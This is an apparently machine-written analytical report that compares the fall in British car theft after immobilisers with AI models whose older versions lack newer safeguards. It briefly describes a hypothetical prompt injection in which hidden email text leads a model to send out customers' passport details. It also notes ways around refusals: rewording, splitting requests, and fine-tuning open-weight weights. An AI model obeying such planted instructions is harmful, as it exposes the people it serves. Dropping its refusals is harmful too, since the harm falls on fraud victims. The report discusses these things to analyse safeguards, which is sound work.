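# Built-in and retrofitted protection: what the decline of British joyriding suggests about old AI models still in service

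## What an immobiliser does, and what counts as an unprotected AI model

Joyriding means taking a car to drive it for excitement or transport and then abandoning it. It was very common in Britain around 1990 and is much rarer today. Vehicle crime of all kinds in England and Wales fell by about four fifths after the mid-1990s. A popular explanation is that manufacturers began fitting new cars with immobilisers, electronic devices that stop an engine from starting without the right key, while older cars without them were gradually scrapped. AI developers now release some new models with safeguards that earlier ones lacked, but the earlier models remain in use. If immobilisers in new cars and the scrapping of old ones ended mass joyriding, will safer new AI models and the retirement of old ones solve the problem of unsafe models still in service?

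*Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a research report from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tentatively attributes between a quarter and a half of the fall in vehicle thefts to immobilisers, so other causes probably account for much of the decline. There appears to be no literature on the equivalent question for AI models. Criminologists have studied cars and AI researchers have studied safeguards, so connecting the two requires an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how closely the parts of the two cases match.

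### How the device works

Before immobilisers, a thief who had got into a car could start it by joining the wires behind the ignition lock (hot-wiring), so that current flowed as if someone had turned the key. Morgan and colleagues cite interviews with car thieves from Greater Manchester, published in 1992, in which 20 per cent claimed they could get in and drive away within 30 seconds and another 18 per cent within a minute.

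An immobiliser adds a check that hot-wiring does not touch. In the transponder type, which manufacturers came to favour, the check runs like this:

1. The driver puts the key in the ignition and turns it. The head of the key contains a small chip, the transponder.
2. A coil around the ignition lock gives off a weak electromagnetic field. The field powers the chip, which sends back a code by radio.
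3. The car's engine computer compares that code with the codes in its memory.
4. If the code matches, the computer turns on the fuel and the ignition. If the code is wrong, or none arrives, the engine stays dead, whatever the thief has done to the wires.

The exchange between key and car takes less than a second. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 95/56/EC* (1995) made immobilisers compulsory in new passenger cars from October 1998. The device must either disable at least two separate circuits that the car needs to run, such as the starter motor and the fuel supply, or use a code to block at least one essential control unit. An electronic key needs at least 50,000 possible codes. One way to meet the standard is to allow no more than 5,000 attempts a day, so that a thief would need ten days to try every code. It should also be impossible to defeat the device quickly and discreetly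 with cheap, widely available tools.

The directive also requires the immobiliser to set itself "without supplementary action from the driver". It can do so when the driver switches off and opens a door, within five minutes of the key leaving the lock, or when the driver locks the car. This matters because the car security devices with the strongest evidence behind them, according to Morgan and colleagues, all worked without the driver having to know or do anything. Most drivers do not know that they have an immobiliser. The British Crime Survey of 2006/07, which relied on owners' answers, implied that 46 per cent of cars had one. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) estimate the true share at 70 per cent or more, based on the age of the cars on the road.

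Australian figures suggest how much an immobiliser's design matters. Potter and Thomas, in *Engine Immobilisers*, compared thefts in 2000, outside Western Australia, of cars built from 1992 onwards. Thieves took 23.4 of every 10,000 cars with an encrypted transponder system and 47.8 of every 10,000 with no factory immobiliser. Two other designs had higher theft rates than cars with no factory immobiliser. The rate was 62.6 where the driver had to do something to switch the system on, and 63.0 for a common design that combined an encrypted radio remote with a timer that released the immobiliser some time after a failed attempt to start the engine. Thieves want some models more than others, so these figures cannot prove that the weaker devices were useless, but they are a good reason not to assume that all immobilisers protect equally well.

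### How protection spreads through a fleet

The fleet is all the cars on the road at a given time, and a device's penetration is the share of the fleet that has it. Factory-fitted protection enters the fleet only in new cars, so its penetration can rise only as fast as new cars arrive and old ones leave. Cars leave through scrappage, when they wear out or when an insurer writes them off after a crash.

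Cars are replaced slowly. Between 1994 and 2013, only about eight per cent of the cars on British roads were less than a year old, and van Ours and Vollaard estimate that replacing nearly every car takes about 25 years. They also point out that the change affects different thieves at different times. Professionals who want nearly new cars to resell run out of unprotected ones within a few years, but joyriders can make do with old cars, which are the last to gain protection.

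The quicker route is a retrofit, which adds protection to a product already in service. Morgan and colleagues found little evidence of people voluntarily fitting electronic immobilisers to cars they already had. In *The engine immobiliser*, van Ours and Vollaard (2016) estimate that 34 cars must carry the device, at 50 euros each, to avert one theft. That comes to 1,700 euros per theft averted, which may be good value for a country. But a single owner will probably never benefit from the device, which may explain why so few seem to have fitted one.

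Partial protection can also shift attacks from protected targets to unprotected ones, which criminologists call displacement. A thief who cannot start a new car, for example, may take an old one instead. How much displacement to expect depends on whether opportunity causes crime. According to the criminologist Ronald Clarke, whom Morgan and colleagues quote, removing opportunity should reduce crime if opportunity is itself a cause, but should just move crime elsewhere if opportunity affects only when and where people offend. The result for cars was in between, as thieves turned to older vehicles but total thefts still fell.

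### Models, versions and safeguards

The AI models in this report are general-purpose, which means they can answer questions, write text and produce computer code. A developer trains such a model by using computers to adjust a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's output is good enough to release. A model version is one finished set of these numbers with its own name. Releasing a successor does not change the old version, and a business that has built software around the old version may keep using it for as long as it can. The AI equivalent of the fleet is therefore every version in use at a given time.

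A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people reach it over the internet. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes such a model, from the user's side, as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text. The procedure may include several models and extra processing before and after them. The provider can change any of this without the user's help, and can also stop serving a version. The date it does so is that version's retirement, and the advance notice is called deprecation.

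The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights and the code needed to run them, so anyone can download, keep and alter a copy. These models can be new and capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the leading proprietary ones, and that their benefits include spreading power more widely and making safety research possible.

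A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse or hijack. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. They add filters, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. They can also remove dangerous material from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes developers layering safeguards at different stages so that the failure of one does less damage, a strategy known as defence-in-depth.

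Stronger safeguards have often arrived with new models, much as immobilisers arrived with new cars. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### How the parts match

The comparison needs two columns for AI because the counterpart of the car thief can be either an outsider, who subverts a system that someone else is operating (hijacking), or the operator, who uses the model to do harm (misuse).

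| Part | Cars | AI: hijacking | AI: misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | A stranger | An outsider | The operator |
| Owner | The driver, who would lose the car | The operator, who suffers the attack | The operator, while other people suffer the harm |
| Car | One vehicle in the fleet | A model version in use | A model version in use |
| Lock | The immobiliser | Training and filters that block an outsider's instructions | Refusals, filters and gaps in the training data |
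| Scrapyard | Scrappage, one car at a time | Retirement of hosted versions; no equivalent for open-weight copies | Retirement of hosted versions; no equivalent for open-weight copies |

Scrapping old cars is only a loose analogy for retiring AI models, because cars wear out and model weights do not. A provider decides when to retire a hosted version and can withdraw it from every customer on the same day, whereas old cars leave the road gradually. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model will run for as long as someone has a suitable computer.

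The analogy between a car's immobiliser and a language model's safeguards is weaker than it looks. A car thief nearly always has to drive the car away, and Morgan and colleagues argue that this gives security a clear "break-point" to target. Burglary has no such point, since a burglar can try every door and window. A language model is probably more like a house than a car, because a person who meets a refusal can reword the request, split it into innocent-looking pieces or try another language, and a safeguard has to hold against all of these.

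People who misuse AI models may well prefer old ones, as joyriders preferred old cars. Anyone who needs the most capable hosted model has to face the newest safeguards, but someone whose purpose an older model serves just as well can avoid them, and may never notice that newer models have become harder to abuse.

### Who wants the lock

In a hypothetical case of hijacking, a travel agency uses an AI model to read customers' emails and change their bookings. A stranger sends an email with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward recent customers' passport details to an outside address, and the model forwards them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Because the agency is the victim, it has good reason to want a safeguard, and to move to a newer version of the model if that version resists prompt injection better.

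Suppose a fraudster runs an open-weight model on a home computer and asks it to write a thousand messages to pensioners, each claiming to be from a grandchild who urgently needs money. The model refuses. Nobody has broken into anything, because the fraudster is the operator, and the refusal protects the people the fraudster means to rob. The fraudster sees the safeguard as a fault in the product, and the obvious next step is to remove it or find a version without it.

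The immobiliser belongs in the same category as the travel agency. Van Ours and Vollaard class it as victim precaution, meaning something that potential victims do, or are legally required to do, to lower their own risk. They argue that people tend to do too little even to protect themselves, because theft is rare (an average American household suffers a vehicle theft once every 170 years) and public funds cover some of the cost of crime. Regulation could solve this by requiring the device in every new car, because drivers had no reason to remove it. With an AI safeguard against misuse, the people it is meant to stop do have a reason to remove it. That makes it more like the speed limiter on a moped, which protects other people from the rider and which some riders remove.

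Whether an operator can remove a model's safeguards depends on who holds the weights. The operator of a hosted model can try to talk the model past its safeguards but cannot delete them, because they are on the provider's computers. The operator of an open-weight model has the weights and can retrain them. For that reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for assessments of what an open-weight model could do after malicious fine-tuning (further training with harmful intent). It also notes that rigorous methods for estimating the worst case do not yet exist.

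The word "unprotected" is therefore harder to apply to a model than to a car. A reasonable working test, taken from the immobiliser directive, is whether someone can defeat the protection quickly, without attracting attention, using cheap tools that anybody can get. An open-weight model is unprotected against misuse if an operator can train away its refusals in this way, even if it refused every dangerous request on the day of its release. An old hosted version with poor refusals may still be protected if its provider runs good filters around it. The same version can also be protected against misuse but not against hijacking, or the reverse, so whoever applies the test has to specify the attack.

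Counting unprotected models is harder still. Home Office researchers could estimate the share of cars with immobilisers from the ages of registered cars and the date immobilisers became a legal requirement. Nothing comparable exists for open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers publish little about their safeguards and generally do not report whether these resist tampering.

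## Britain: immobilisers in new cars only, 1992 to 2013

Immobilisers spread in Britain as new cars fitted with them replaced old ones. No law required owners to protect a car already on the road, and few did so voluntarily, so Britain is a good test of what replacement can achieve by itself. Morgan and colleagues followed the process from 1991, when almost no vehicle had an electronic immobiliser, to 2013, when nearly all did.

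Police in England and Wales recorded 597,519 thefts of vehicles in 1993, the peak year, and 75,330 in 2013, about an eighth as many. The more familiar claim that vehicle crime fell to a fifth of its peak also counts thefts from vehicles, such as stolen radios, which fell less. The risk to any one vehicle fell further still, because the number on the road kept growing. In Great Britain, which includes Scotland, thieves took about 26 of every 1,000 vehicles in 1991 and about 2.3 of every 1,000 in 2013. (Anyone checking the sum should know that the text of the Home Office report misprints the 1991 vehicle total as 245,110,000. The right figure, 24,511,000, is in its table.)

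### The peak of the early 1990s

Recorded thefts rose by nearly half between 1989 and 1991, while car security was improving. Researchers who tried the doors of parked cars found 22 per cent unlocked in 1971 and only four per cent in 1992. By 1991, 35 per cent of households' main cars had central locking and 23 per cent had an alarm. Another 23 per cent had some kind of immobiliser, usually a mechanical bar clamped to the steering wheel. These devices were either too weak or too rare to stop thieves. When researchers interviewed British car thieves in 1992, none mentioned electronic immobilisers.

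The Home Office responded by trying to embarrass the manufacturers. Its first Car Theft Index, published in 1992, ranked types of car by thefts relative to the number on the road. The Home Office hoped that buyers would avoid the worst models and that manufacturers would then fit better security. Morgan and colleagues doubt that buyers paid much attention. Other European countries protected their fleets just as quickly without, as far as they know, any such index, while the United States had published theft rankings since the 1980s and moved more slowly. They accept that the index may have helped bring manufacturers into talks and sped up legislation.

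The index proved more useful as research data. Later editions covered every year from 1996 to 2005 and recorded when each stolen car was first registered, so researchers could check whether thieves were avoiding the newer, protected cars.

### Counting joyriders

Police figures do not record why somebody took a car, so researchers guess the motive from whether the car was found. If it was, the thief was probably a joyrider or somebody who wanted a lift home. If it wasn't, the thief had probably sold it abroad or broken it up for parts.

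The guess is often wrong. Some thieves strip a car for parts and burn the shell, and others take a car for its stereo and then dump it. Both kinds of theft are for money but look like joyriding in the figures. Joyriders and professionals are also sometimes the same people. Thieves interviewed in the early 1990s said they had stolen their first car mainly for excitement or to relieve boredom, but carried on mainly for the money.

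With that caution, the figures suggest that joyriding was losing ground to theft for profit well before immobilisers appeared. The share of stolen cars recovered fell from around 80 per cent to around 60 per cent in the years up to the early 1990s. According to the national crime survey, thefts in which the vehicle was never recovered, or came back with something missing, made up more than 80 per cent of the rise in thefts between 1987 and 1993. Thefts in which the vehicle came back intact, the best available sign of joyriding, were numerous but stable, so joyriding was shrinking as a share of a sharply rising total but not yet falling in number.

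After the peak, both kinds of theft fell together for several years. The share of stolen cars that were recovered did not change significantly between 1995 and 2000/01. It then dropped sharply between 2001/02 and 2003/04, as expected if immobilisers were stopping casual thieves more effectively than professionals. Van Ours and Vollaard found a similar pattern in the Netherlands, where immobilisers reduced theft about twice as much in the two cheapest classes of car, which casual thieves tend to take, as in the more expensive ones. The decline of joyriding therefore seems to have had two stages, and only the later one looks like an effect of immobilisers.

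### How long the old cars lasted

Many manufacturers fitted immobilisers before the European rule took effect in October 1998. A trade survey in 1996 found them as standard equipment on 95 per cent of new British-made models and 74 per cent of imported ones. These figures probably overstate the industry's progress, since other researchers found that small cars, which made up just over 60 per cent of the fleet, did not widely have immobilisers until about 1997.

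Nobody counted the immobilisers on British roads, so Morgan and colleagues estimated the number. They assumed that no new vehicle had one in 1991, that every new vehicle had one from 1997, and that the share rose linearly in between. They applied those shares to the number of vehicles of each age still on the road. Their estimates exclude retrofitted immobilisers. Some of the results for Great Britain are below.

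| Year | Vehicles with an immobiliser | Share of fleet | Vehicles without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1.3 million | 5% | 23.5 million |
| 1997 | 7.6 million | 28% | 19.4 million |
| 2000 | 15.1 million | 52% | 13.8 million |
| 2002 | 20.7 million | 68% | 9.8 million |
| 2005 | 28.0 million | 85% | 4.9 million |
| 2010 | 32.9 million | 97% | 1.2 million |
| 2013 | 34.4 million | 98% | 0.7 million |

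On these assumptions no unprotected vehicle joined the fleet after 1996, so from then on the last column also shows how fast the old vehicles were being scrapped. Their number halved in the five years to 2002, halved again in the three years to 2005, and then halved about every two and a half years until 2010.

Unprotected vehicles left the road at an increasing rate because cars wear out faster as they age. In 1997 many of these vehicles were only a few years old, and just ten per cent of them left the road in the following year. By 2006 even the youngest were about ten years old, and 26 per cent left in a single year. The rate later fell, to 16 per cent in 2013. The remaining vehicles may have been ones that their owners were deliberately looking after, though this is a guess.

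The slow start did the most harm. By 1997 the problem had in principle been solved for new cars, but 72 per cent of the vehicles on the road still had no immobiliser. The number of vehicles without one took another five years to halve.

### Where the thieves went

It is hard to tell from British data how much theft shifted to older cars. The best estimate comes from the Netherlands, where the same European rule applied. Van Ours and Vollaard had records of every car stolen there between 1995 and 2008. They picked 24 common models that manufacturers had sold both with and without an immobiliser, so they could compare, for example, a protected Volkswagen Golf with an unprotected one.

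Newer cars differ from older ones in other ways, and the study had to allow for this. It used an equation of roughly this form:

ln(theft rate) = β × (share of cars with an immobiliser) + adjustments for calendar year, age of car, model and year of manufacture

The key estimate is β, the effect of the immobiliser after adjusting for other factors. It can be separated from the effect of a car's year of manufacture because immobilisers became standard at different times in different models, between 1995 and 1998.

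They report that an immobiliser reduced a car's risk of theft by 72 per cent. But once protected versions of a model were on sale, cars without the device had a 26 per cent higher theft rate. The net reduction was therefore 46 per cent, so displacement cancelled 36 per cent of the benefit. The displacement estimate is imprecise, with a standard error half its size.

All three percentages probably need some adjustment. The equation uses the logarithm of the theft rate, and the working paper reports its coefficients directly as percentages, a shortcut that works for small changes but overstates large falls. An exact conversion reduces the 72 per cent to about 51 and the 46 to about 37. The final version, which van Ours and Vollaard published in 2016, puts the net reduction at 40 per cent, but the Home Office used the earlier figure of 46.

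British thieves seem to have behaved much like Dutch ones. In 1997 they took about 20 of every 1,000 cars registered in 1990, and in 2003 they took more than 30, although theft as a whole had fallen. Some of that rise may have nothing to do with immobilisers, because the cars had aged from seven years to thirteen and British thieves had always liked old cars. Comparing cars of the same age gives better evidence of displacement. Ten-year-old cars were among thieves' favourites in 1996, but by 2005 every age group up to ten years had a below-average theft rate.

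Other thieves went after the keys. In the crime survey, the share of vehicle thefts in which the offender used a key rose from nine per cent in 1995 to 46 per cent in 2013/14, while the share involving a forced lock fell from 65 per cent to 18. The 2013/14 figures are based on only 43 thefts, and because total thefts fell so much, thefts with a key probably became rarer too. Even so, the change did some harm. Police data from Northumbria and Greater Manchester showed that thieves had used keys to take 85 per cent of the stolen cars registered after 1997, most often after breaking into a house to get them. The police record such a case as a burglary, so the official count of vehicle thefts slightly overstates the fall.

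### From cars protected to thefts prevented

The simplest way to make a rough estimate of how much theft immobilisers should have prevented in Britain each year is to multiply the share of the fleet that had them by the Dutch estimate of the net reduction in theft. For 2000, multiplying the Home Office's fleet share of 52 per cent by 46 per cent gives 24 per cent fewer thefts than there would otherwise have been.

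The table below repeats the calculation for other years and for two other values: 40 per cent, from the published Dutch study, and 80 per cent, the highest Morgan and colleagues tried in their model. The final column gives the actual change in thefts per vehicle in Great Britain. These are rough calculations from the Home Office's figures, not published results.

| Year | Fleet protected | Expected fall at 40% | Expected fall at 46% | Expected fall at 80% | Actual change since 1991 |
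|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 5% | 2% | 2% | 4% | up 1% |
| 1997 | 28% | 11% | 13% | 22% | down 37% |
| 2000 | 52% | 21% | 24% | 42% | down 51% |
| 2005 | 85% | 34% | 39% | 68% | down 73% |
| 2013 | 98% | 39% | 45% | 79% | down 91% |

Theft fell further and sooner than immobilisers can easily explain. The gap is widest in 1997, by which time the theft rate had dropped by 37 per cent. Even a device that stopped 80 per cent of thefts, with no displacement, would have cut the rate by only 22 per cent.

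The simple method also overstates the protection in the early years, because it treats all cars as equally attractive to thieves. In 1996, according to the Car Theft Index, thieves took 28 of every 1,000 cars registered in the 1980s or earlier and only 12 of every 1,000 registered in the 1990s. Cars from 1985 had the highest rate. The first cars to get immobilisers were brand new, and thieves would have left most of them alone anyway, so protecting five per cent of the fleet protects a good deal less than five per cent of the cars that thieves would have taken.

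Morgan and colleagues modelled thieves' preference for older cars by giving each age of car its own theft rate. They then calculated when total thefts would fall more than five per cent below their 1991 level, allowing for growth in the number of vehicles. If immobilisers had a net effect of 40 per cent, this would happen in 2003. The simple method, with the same allowance for growth, gives 2000, so the preference delayed the benefit by about three years. With a net effect of 60 per cent, the model's date was 2000, and with 80 per cent it was 1999, still six years after 1993.

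When the model uses the Dutch figure of 46 per cent, immobilisers account for around 43 per cent of the drop in thefts between 1992 and 2013, or about four million fewer thefts over the period.

### Seven countries and the halfway mark

If immobilisers do little until they are widespread, theft should fall sharply at a predictable time in each country, and later in countries that adopted them more slowly. Morgan and colleagues tested this on seven countries. They estimated the year in which half of each country's fleet had immobilisers, then compared thefts in the five years before and after. Their burglary figures are a useful check because immobilisers do not directly prevent burglary.

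| Country | Half the fleet protected | Vehicle theft, five years before | Vehicle theft, five years after | Burglary, five years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | down 33% | down 41% | down 29% |
| Scotland | 2000 | down 31% | down 35% | down 33% |
| Netherlands | 2000 | down 5% | down 44% | up 5% |
| Sweden | 2000 | up 9% | down 39% | down 16% |
| Australia | 2000 | up 9% | down 46% | down 40% |
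| United States | 2006 | down 2% | down 34% | down 4% |
| Canada | 2006 | down 6% | down 46% | down 24% |

Theft trends in the seven countries had little in common before the halfway mark, and in two of them theft was still rising. Afterwards theft fell by 34 to 46 per cent in every country. In North America, where immobilisers spread more slowly, the fall came about six years later than in Europe. This pattern is hard to explain as coincidence, and it is the best evidence in the Home Office report that immobilisers reduced theft nationally.

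The burglary column shows that the Netherlands and the United States provide the main support for the argument. Vehicle theft fell steeply in both while burglary hardly moved, so something specific to vehicles must have caused the fall. In Scotland the two crimes fell almost equally, and in Australia nearly so. A general decline in theft would have produced much the same pattern in those two countries.

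The halfway dates are also less certain than they look in a table. Morgan and colleagues found very little evidence about Sweden and assumed that it resembled its neighbours. For the United States, they cite an estimate by two other research teams that only about 30 per cent of cars had an immobiliser by 2010. They think that figure is somewhat low, but if it is right, American theft fell well before half the fleet was protected. The 50 per cent mark is also a convenient marker for the stage at which unprotected cars are becoming hard to find, not a threshold set by the theory.

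Local figures from England and Wales show the same convergence. Between 1991 and 1995, vehicle theft rose in 23 of 42 police force areas and fell in 19. It fell in all 42 between 2001 and 2005, and again between 2006 and 2010.

All seven countries mostly had to wait for drivers to buy new cars. Morgan and colleagues conclude that theft would have fallen sooner if the law had covered every vehicle, as West Germany's law on steering locks did in the 1960s.

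### The dispute over causes

The Home Office's main estimate, that immobilisers account for between a quarter and a half of the fall in vehicle theft, combines two calculations. The upper end comes from the model described above. The lower end comes from a comparison with burglary, used as a proxy for the general inclination to steal. Until 1992, vehicle thefts in England and Wales stayed at about 45 per cent of burglaries. The ratio then fell by 0.8 percentage points a year, and from 2004 by 2.4 points a year. The researchers decided in advance to look for two breaks in the trend, but a statistical search picked the dates, which roughly match the arrival of immobilisers and their spread to most of the fleet. If the old ratio had held, there would have been about 196,000 thefts in 2013, compared with 63,000 in the fitted model. The difference is about a quarter of the total fall since 1992.

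Morgan and colleagues call this a lower bound because immobilisers may also have prevented some burglaries. It may not be one, because immobilisers also drove some thieves to break into houses for car keys. If immobilisers caused more burglaries than they prevented, the burglary figures are too high and the method overstates the effect of immobilisers.

They are more confident that immobilisers did not start the decline. About one vehicle in 20 had one when thefts peaked in 1993. Recorded thefts then fell by about 208,000 in the five years to 1998, when most vehicles were still unprotected, and by only 97,000 in the next five. Between 1996 and 1997 the theft rate fell by 17 per cent for cars registered in the 1990s and by 16 per cent for older ones, very few of which can have had an immobiliser. Burglary was falling at the same time.

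The main opponents are criminologists who favour the security hypothesis, the idea that better security is the main reason crime of all kinds has fallen in rich countries. In *The great American car crime decline*, Farrell (2025) goes further than the Home Office and argues that immobilisers probably explain the whole fall in car theft, in Britain and elsewhere. Car theft is often a young offender's first crime, and thieves use stolen cars to commit other offences, so on this view immobilisers might have reduced other crime too.

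Farrell answers the objection about timing by arguing that manufacturers introduced immobilisers earlier, from the mid-1980s, and were fitting them widely to the most frequently stolen models from 1988. If a large share of thieves target a few models, protecting those models first will reduce theft by far more than their share of the fleet. The American part of the study uses reports to Congress and data that manufacturers filed with the government. It finds that theft of models with immobilisers fell 80 per cent relative to a matched group of other vehicles, and that theft of new, protected cars fell before theft of older ones.

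Early protection of the most tempting models may well explain some of the fall in professional theft, which had driven most of the rise before 1993. It is a much less convincing explanation for the fall in joyriding. British theft rates were highest among cars about ten years old, which were not protected by devices fitted to expensive new models in 1988. Thieves might have given up on old cars too if they could not tell which ones had the device, but Morgan and colleagues report that van Ours and Vollaard looked for this effect in the Netherlands and did not find it.

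Farrell thinks the Dutch study understates the immobiliser's effect. Its data begin in 1995, when about one Dutch car in five already had the device. It leaves out luxury and sports cars, which had high theft rates and got protection early. It also measures displacement in the years when unprotected cars were easiest to find. The point about displacement is a good one, because by 2013 only about two per cent of British cars were unprotected, so far less theft can have shifted to old cars than in the 1990s. The true effect in the later years is therefore probably larger than 46 per cent, and the immobiliser's share of the whole decline may be near the top of the Home Office's range or above it, though none of this closes the gap in 1997.

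Supporters of the security hypothesis also point to the British Crime Survey, in which cars with both an immobiliser and central locking were up to 25 times less likely to be stolen than cars with no security. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the devices because it does not adjust for other differences, such as the car's age or where its owner lives. It also relies on owners' unreliable knowledge of whether their cars had immobilisers. If better security had reversed the trend in thefts, attempted thefts should have risen for a while as thieves tried and failed to start protected cars. In the survey, attempts rose slightly between 1993 and 1995 while completed thefts fell, but neither change was statistically significant.

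The Home Office report considers several possible reasons other than immobilisers why theft began to fall. Unemployment rose and fell almost in step with theft in the early 1990s, but crime did not rise in the 2008 recession. Immobilisers could explain that for cars, since 94 per cent of vehicles had one by then, but burglary did not rise either. The prison population grew by about half between 1993 and 1998, which must have taken some prolific thieves off the streets, but Canadian crime fell in the same decade without any such increase. Police numbers barely changed around the time theft began to fall, so they probably do not explain it.

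Heroin is the possible explanation with the most interesting evidence. The number of users in Britain rose from the low thousands to the hundreds of thousands, and many of them stole to pay for the drug. In most of England and Wales the sharpest rise came in the late 1980s and early 1990s, just before theft peaked. But people who steal to buy heroin are not joyriding, so the epidemic explains stolen stereos and cars broken up for parts better than it explains cars abandoned after a night out. A change in young people, who also began to drink and smoke less, may better explain the decline in joyriding in the late 1990s. Such changes are gradual, however, and do not explain why theft began to fall so suddenly.

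The Merseyside police area, around Liverpool, helps to separate the effects of heroin and immobilisers on crime, because its heroin epidemic came early. Heroin use there rose steeply in the early 1980s and was declining by the 1990s, when it was still spreading in most other places. Burglary and thefts from vehicles in Merseyside peaked in the mid-1980s, years ahead of the rest of the country, as we would expect if heroin drove these crimes. Thefts of vehicles, however, fluctuated around the same level until 2000, then fell sharply just as the share of Britain's vehicles with immobilisers reached half.

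## West Germany, Western Australia and Winnipeg: protection required on older cars

British law did not require protection on older cars, so it spread only as those cars wore out. Three other places required protection on cars already on the road: West Germany in the early 1960s, Western Australia from 1999 and the Canadian city of Winnipeg from 2007. Theft fell in all three. The authorities in Western Australia and Winnipeg first offered owners a subsidy or a free device, then made protection compulsory when too few accepted.

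### West Germany's steering locks

A steering column lock keeps the steering wheel from turning when the key is out, so a thief who has hot-wired the engine still cannot steer. Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, compared its effects in West Germany, Britain and the United States. West Germany acted first, requiring an approved anti-theft device on every new car from 1 July 1961 and on every car already in use by 30 June 1962. Morgan and colleagues give 1961 for all vehicles, which leaves out the extra year for older ones. The law also applied to motorcycles and mopeds that could reach 25 kilometres an hour. It allowed gearbox locks and devices that stopped the engine, but all manufacturers chose the steering lock. A central testing facility had to approve each design.

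In 1963, the first full year in which every car had to have a lock, there were 20 per cent fewer vehicle thefts than in 1960. The number was back at its old level by 1970, but there were many more vehicles, so each one was still less likely to be stolen. Between 1969 and 1980 thefts rose by 92 per cent and the number of vehicles by 91 per cent.

The 20 per cent fall covers motorcycles and mopeds as well as cars. The law's immediate effect on car theft is unknown, because there are no separate figures for cars before 1963. In 1976 Home Office researchers reported a fall of 63 per cent for cars alone, but Webb explains that this was a mistake, because the German police had included motorcycles in their figures before 1963 and left them out afterwards.

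The later trends are clearer. The theft rate for cars and other vehicles with at least four wheels kept falling through the 1970s, while thefts of mopeds and motorcycles soared, reaching 70 per cent of all vehicle thefts by 1980. Perhaps the locks worked badly on two-wheelers, since handlebars give a thief more leverage and it is easy to lift the front wheel and push the machine away. Or perhaps thieves moved from cars to mopeds slow enough to be exempt from the lock requirement. Small mopeds, with engines of 50 cc or less, made up between 72 and 86 per cent of the country's mopeds and motorcycles in the years Webb checked, but engine size does not show how many of them were exempt.

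Around 1980 West Germany began enforcing helmet use, which made thieves riding motorcycles without helmets easy to spot. Motorcycle thefts fell by about 100,000 within six years. Webb found no sign that the thieves returned to stealing cars, which fits a suggestion by the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Patricia Harris that protecting every car within a short period had destroyed a culture of car theft among the young. However, Morgan and colleagues say the original study of the helmet law found some evidence of a shift to cars, though it was much smaller than the fall in motorcycle theft. These figures only weakly support the idea that a sudden change can break a habit for good.

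### The same lock on new cars only

British manufacturers agreed to fit steering locks to all new cars from 1971, and American manufacturers began in 1969. Neither country required them on older cars. In Britain, vehicle thefts were 42 per cent higher in 1973 than in 1969. The locks protected the cars that had them. New cars fell from 20.9 per cent of stolen vehicles in the study sample to 5.1 per cent, but the risk to older cars without locks nearly doubled. In 1973, 37 per cent of London's cars had a lock. Researchers at the time expected casual theft to start falling when the share reached about 81 per cent, in 1980, and the national theft rate levelled off around then.

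Owners of older British cars got advice instead of a law. Riley (1980) describes an advertising campaign aimed mainly at people whose cars had no steering lock. The campaign's main recommendation was never to leave a car unlocked.

In the United States, cars with steering locks made up 58 per cent of the fleet in 1974 but only 45 per cent of thefts. Their risk of theft was about 40 per cent lower than that of other cars, although some of the difference must be due to age. The theft rate fell as soon as the rule took effect in 1970, which looks too quick for the rule to be the cause, since it applied only to new cars. Thefts from inside vehicles, which a steering lock cannot prevent, fell at the same time. The later decline in car theft, which lasted until 1983, is better evidence that the locks worked, because thefts from vehicles were then rising steeply. Webb thinks the locks worked faster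 in America than in Britain because Americans replaced their cars sooner.

Besides covering more cars, West Germany may have had better locks than Britain, which could explain some of its advantage. In 1971 London's traffic police reported that they could defeat many of the new British locks when they needed to move an illegally parked car. Britain had no central testing, and the police thought many of the designs were poor.

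### Western Australia: a duty at resale

In 1996, Western Australia's vehicle theft rate was about a fifth above the national average, and people were dying in high-speed police chases. The state government responded in 1997 by offering 30 Australian dollars off the price of an immobiliser to anyone who wanted one. Potter and Thomas call the offer reasonably successful, but by 1999 fewer owners were using it.

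From 1 July 1999 Western Australia required an immobiliser on every new passenger car, two years before the rest of Australia. It also required one on any car less than 25 years old when it changed hands. The subsidy continued at 50 dollars until September 2001, according to Brown (2013), in *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products*.

Second-hand cars are sold often enough for this requirement to take effect quickly. By the end of 2000, eighteen months into the scheme, about 249,000 vehicles had a retrofitted immobiliser, or 27 per cent of those that would otherwise have had none. Both figures are calculated from the theft rates that Potter and Thomas published. During 2000 alone the number of unprotected vehicles fell by 21 per cent, whereas in Britain only ten per cent of unprotected vehicles left the road in the year after 1997. The researchers assumed, without inspecting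 the Australian cars, that every car sold after June 1999 had an immobiliser, as the law required. They counted cars fitted under the earlier voluntary scheme as unprotected.

#### How well the retrofits worked

Potter and Thomas found that thieves in Western Australia took 73.8 of every 10,000 retrofitted vehicles in 2000, compared with 109.9 of every 10,000 with no immobiliser. Vehicles in both groups were about 15 years old on average, so the retrofit seems to have reduced the risk by about a third. Retrofitted old cars were still at much higher risk than new ones with a factory-fitted immobiliser that met the Australian Standard, for which the rate was 28.7 per 10,000.

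They suggest two reasons: that some installers had fitted the device badly, and that some thieves knew how to bypass it. Their evidence is slight, consisting of a few known examples of faulty installation and two newspaper articles from March and April 1999, before the compulsory scheme began.

The vehicles with factory-fitted immobilisers were also less than two years old on average, and thieves prefer old cars. The published figures can roughly separate the effect of age from that of the immobiliser if nearly all the vehicles with an approved factory immobiliser dated from 1992 or later, as they did elsewhere in Australia. The table gives thefts per 10,000 vehicles.

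| Year of manufacture | No immobiliser | Retrofitted | Factory-fitted to the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 or earlier | 145 | 103 | almost none |
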